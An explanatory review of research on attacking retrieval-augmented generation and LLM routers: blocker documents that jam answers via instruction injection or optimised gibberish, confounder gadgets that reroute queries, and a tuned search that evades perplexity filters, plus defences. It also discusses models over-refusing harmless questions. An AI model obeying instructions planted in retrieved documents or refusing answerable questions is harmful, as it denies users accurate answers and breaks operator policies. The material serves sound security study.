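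In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches from a database. An embedding model turns every document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the closest documents, and puts them in the language model's prompt along with the question.

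Many of these databases contain text from strangers, such as reviews, forum posts and web pages. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a stranger can add a single document that makes the system decline to answer a chosen question. They call this *jamming* and the added document a *blocker document*. A restaurant owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or an employee to hide customer complaints.

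In their threat model, the attacker can add one document and edit it repeatedly, but can't change or remove anyone else's. The attacker has black-box access and doesn't know which language model or embedding model the system uses, or how many documents it fetches. The attacker knows the exact wording of the question, which is realistic when a product fills in standard questionnaires or offers a fixed set of questions.

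Users are less likely to notice an attack that causes a refusal than one that causes a false answer, because a refusal contains no claim they can check against other sources. Language models also refuse many harmless questions even when no one is attacking them.

### Three ways to write a blocker

Each blocker begins with a copy of the question, which makes the document look relevant. This was enough for the system to retrieve it more than 97% of the time, and the system never retrieved it for any other question in the tests. The rest of the blocker has to outweigh the genuine documents in the prompt, normally four of them. The team compared three ways of writing this part:

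- *Instruction injection* orders the model to disregard the other documents and refuse. It takes no computing, but it works only on models that obey commands they find in documents.
- An *oracle* model, here GPT-4 Turbo, writes a short passage meant to lead the system to a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes declined to help, and using Claude 3 Opus instead halved the success rate on average.
- *Black-box optimisation*, the team's own method, searches for text that moves the system's answer towards a refusal. The result usually looks like gibberish.

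The search starts with 50 identical tokens (words or pieces of words). In each round, the attacker picks one position at random and tries 32 random replacements. The attacker puts each version in the database, asks the question, and uses a separate embedding model to measure how close the answer is to a refusal. The best version goes into the next round. The limit was 1,000 rounds, or up to about 32,000 trial queries, but the searches stopped after 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries.

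Each trial also requires a new edit to the document. If a website updated its index once a day, 5,000 edits would take almost 14 years. The attacker could practise on a private copy of the system instead, but would have to guess which model to use. The authors acknowledge that many real attackers could make far fewer queries and might face a database that changes in the meantime.

### How often jamming worked

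The team took 100 questions from Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and 100 from MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web documents. They used two embedding models, GTR-base and Contriever, and six open language models. They counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it before the attack but not after.

The table shows the results for Natural Questions with Contriever. The first figure in each cell is for blockers designed to make the system refuse to answer for lack of information, and the second is for blockers designed to make it refuse on safety grounds.

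| Model | Instruction injection | Oracle | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% / 80% | 47% / 32% | 61% / 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% / 61% | 47% / 25% | 60% / 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% / 47% | 53% / 33% | 67% / 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% / 82% | 28% / 19% | 45% / 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% / 50% | 20% / 11% | 50% / 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% / 21% | 29% / 19% | 34% / 45% |

Optimisation jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the setting. Shafran and colleagues judge it worse than instruction injection on Natural Questions but better on MS MARCO. The percentages for Llama-3.1 in the table are based on only 49 questions, because the model had declined to answer the other 51 before any attack.

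Some models stopped answering even when the added text was not optimised. In a smaller test, a copy of the question followed by meaningless filler jammed Llama-2-7B on more than 20% of questions, compared with about 60% for an optimised blocker, but it never jammed Vicuna-7B. Adding two or three blockers instead of one made the attack less effective, probably because the team had optimised each one separately and their effects conflicted.

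Blockers rarely worked on a model other than the one the team had optimised them against. Success rates ranged from 0% to 19% among the six open models, and from 0% to 13% on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team also optimised blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions. The blockers jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team calls its evidence on larger models inconclusive. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems.

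### Are safer models easier to jam?

A model trained to avoid harmful answers may be easier to push into refusing a harmless question. To see whether existing safety tests detect this weakness, the team compared its results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and other qualities. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score of the three models and was the easiest to jam. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B had similar toxicity scores and were about equally hard to jam.

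Shafran and colleagues conclude that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming, and that resistance to jamming should be a safety measure in its own right. Their explanation is plausible, but three models are very few to base a correlation on, and the benchmark had tested a modified version of Mistral. They found no correlation with other safety benchmarks. One of these, SALAD-bench, partly fits the pattern, since it ranks the two Llama-2 models safest and Llama-3 next, while the two Llama-2 models and Llama-3.1 were the easiest to jam. The case for measuring jamming separately doesn't depend on the correlation, because a benchmark without blockers can't measure how well a model resists them.

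### Defences against blockers

The simplest defence is to filter out text with high *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The optimised blockers, which are gibberish, averaged 291, while genuine documents averaged 16, so a filter could separate them almost perfectly. But it would miss blockers written by an oracle model or containing a plain instruction, because they read like normal text.

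Rewording the user's question also worked well, cutting the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%, although the system still retrieved most of the blockers. Without any attack, however, rewording stopped the system from answering in 5% to 14% of cases, though it also produced answers in 6% to 10% of cases where there had been none. Rewording every document in the database cut jamming to under 10%, but this would be expensive and could damage the documents.

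A blocker document is less effective when the system fetches more documents alongside it. Increasing the number fetched from five to ten reduced the jamming rate from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B.

The team also tested two defences that train a model to separate the user's instructions from the text it is reading. The first, StruQ, mostly made optimised blockers more effective. With Mistral, for example, the rate at which they produced safety refusals rose from 25% to 65%, while the success rate of instruction injection fell from 70% to 25%. The second, SecAlign, also trains the model to avoid the responses an attacker wants. It reduced the success rate of optimised blockers to between 5% and 20%, and that of instruction injection to 10% or less, but it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. These tests used only 20 questions, so each question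 accounts for five percentage points.

### Sending easy questions to expensive models

An *LLM router* sends each query to a cheaper or a more expensive language model, depending on how hard the query looks. It usually scores the query and uses the expensive model if the score passes a threshold. The operator sets the threshold to control costs, for example so that about half of the queries go to each model.

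In the 2025 preprint *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues showed that a short piece of meaningless text can make almost any query look hard to a router.

An attacker might want to run up a competitor's bills or get expensive answers at a low price. In a hypothetical example, an app charges one cent per question because it expects to use a cheap model for most of them. If the expensive model costs three cents per question, a user who always reaches it saves two cents each time.

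The attack uses much the same search as the jamming paper, with the router's score as the measure of progress. The attacker runs the search once on an empty query and then puts the resulting text, called a *confounder gadget*, in front of every real query. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work well.

The team tested four open-source routers on open-ended questions from MT-Bench, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of queries that moved from the cheap model to the expensive one when the attacker could see the router's scores.

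| How the router judges a query | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares it with similar past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Predicts how well each model will answer | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Uses a small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses a language model to rate its difficulty | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No query moved the other way. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the attacker built the gadget on one router and used it on another. On MMLU, its success rate then ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair of routers.

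The meaningless text did not generally make the answers worse. With GPT-4 as the expensive model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90% because GPT-4 answered more of the questions. Where the two models were about equally good, quality barely changed. A few responses included a comment on the jumbled characters before answering the question.

### Commercial routers

The team tried their 40 gadgets on commercial routers, whose workings they couldn't see, using 72 MT-Bench questions. The results varied widely:

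- Unify was the most consistently vulnerable. Between 79% and 91% of the queries that had gone to the cheap model moved to the expensive one, and the cost rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the expensive model. The gadgets moved 15% to 21% of the rest, which is only two or three questions.
- OpenRouter sent nearly everything to Llama-3-70B. Nine gadgets moved every query to GPT-4o and raised the total cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect.

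The team left out a fourth router, Martian, because it seemed to ignore the list of models they gave it.

These tests show that an attacker can sometimes fool a commercial router without studying it first. The results varied too much to support a general success rate. One service was highly vulnerable, another was barely affected, and the third's vulnerability depended on which gadget the attacker used. An attacker could try several gadgets on a service like OpenRouter and keep one that worked.

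### Getting past a perplexity filter

The jamming paper left open whether an attacker could produce optimised text natural enough to pass a perplexity filter. The router paper shows that this is possible for gadgets. At first, a filter worked well, catching 97% of the altered queries for one router while wrongly flagging 3% of normal ones.

The team then changed what the search tried to maximise:

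router's score − α × |gadget's perplexity − target perplexity|

The target is the average perplexity of normal queries, and α sets how heavily a mismatch is penalized. Gadgets lose points for being either too strange or too predictable. The same filter caught none of the queries altered with these gadgets. The attack became weaker in some cases but still rerouted between 51% and 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the cheap model.

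Other defences have practical problems. Asking a language model to inspect or reword every query could cost as much as the router saves. An operator could look for users whose queries go to the expensive model unusually often, but some users do ask hard questions, and an attacker could spread queries over many accounts.

### Control plane integrity as a safety problem

Shafran and colleagues use the term *control plane*, borrowed from computer networking, for any system that directs queries among language models. *Control plane integrity* is the ability of such a system to withstand adversarial inputs. They define it in relation to a policy that the operator chooses, such as a maximum fraction ε of queries for the expensive model:

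queries sent to the expensive model / all queries ≤ ε

An attacker who makes the system break the policy violates the system's integrity, even if every answer is correct and harmless. The authors therefore call this an AI safety problem distinct from whether the underlying models resist attack.

The distinction is useful because testing each model alone would not reveal the problem. The technique is less new, since a router is a classifier and researchers have long known how to fool classifiers. The harm in the paper's main experiments is mostly financial, so the word "safety" overstates it. She and her co-authors suggested that attacks on routing could help get harmful material past a system's safeguards, but they left this for others to test.

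Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the safety claim in *RerouteGuard* by using gadgets to push harmful requests towards a weaker model. That model, Mixtral, gave harmful answers to 76% of 250 harmful prompts, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. The attack raised the system's rate of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4% on the router that predicts how well each model will answer. It had much less effect on the other three routers, and the rate fell slightly on the one that uses a language model. These results make the safety claim more convincing, but only for some routers.

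The danger may not require a gadget. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin report in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that routers send jailbreak attempts to weaker models. GPT-5 also has a router, and Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that putting a short phrase before a harmful request could send it to a cheaper, less secure model.

### Router attacks and defences in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original attack on the same four routers, which chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral. The attack moved 86% to 99% of the cheap model's GSM8K queries to GPT-4o, close to the 2025 results. Their analysis of one router may explain this, as easy questions with a gadget looked more like hard questions inside the router than like ordinary easy ones.

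Tang, Yan and colleagues argue in *Route to Rome Attack* that existing attacks don't work in realistic black-box conditions. This claim fits the results on NotDiamond better than those on Unify. In their own attack, they put optimised text after the query instead of before it, and prepare that text using a combination of several substitute routers.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, is a filter that checks queries before they reach the router. It compares each new query with several known normal ones, decides whether each pair belongs to the same category, and takes a majority vote. In their tests it caught all or nearly all of the existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. At a rate of 2.5%, a service with a million normal queries a day would have 25,000 false alarms a day.

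The filter learns from known attacks, so a new kind of gadget might get past it, just as the low-perplexity gadgets got past the earlier filter. The repeat tests used routers and models from 2024 or earlier, so they confirm the original finding but don't show whether newer routers are harder to fool.
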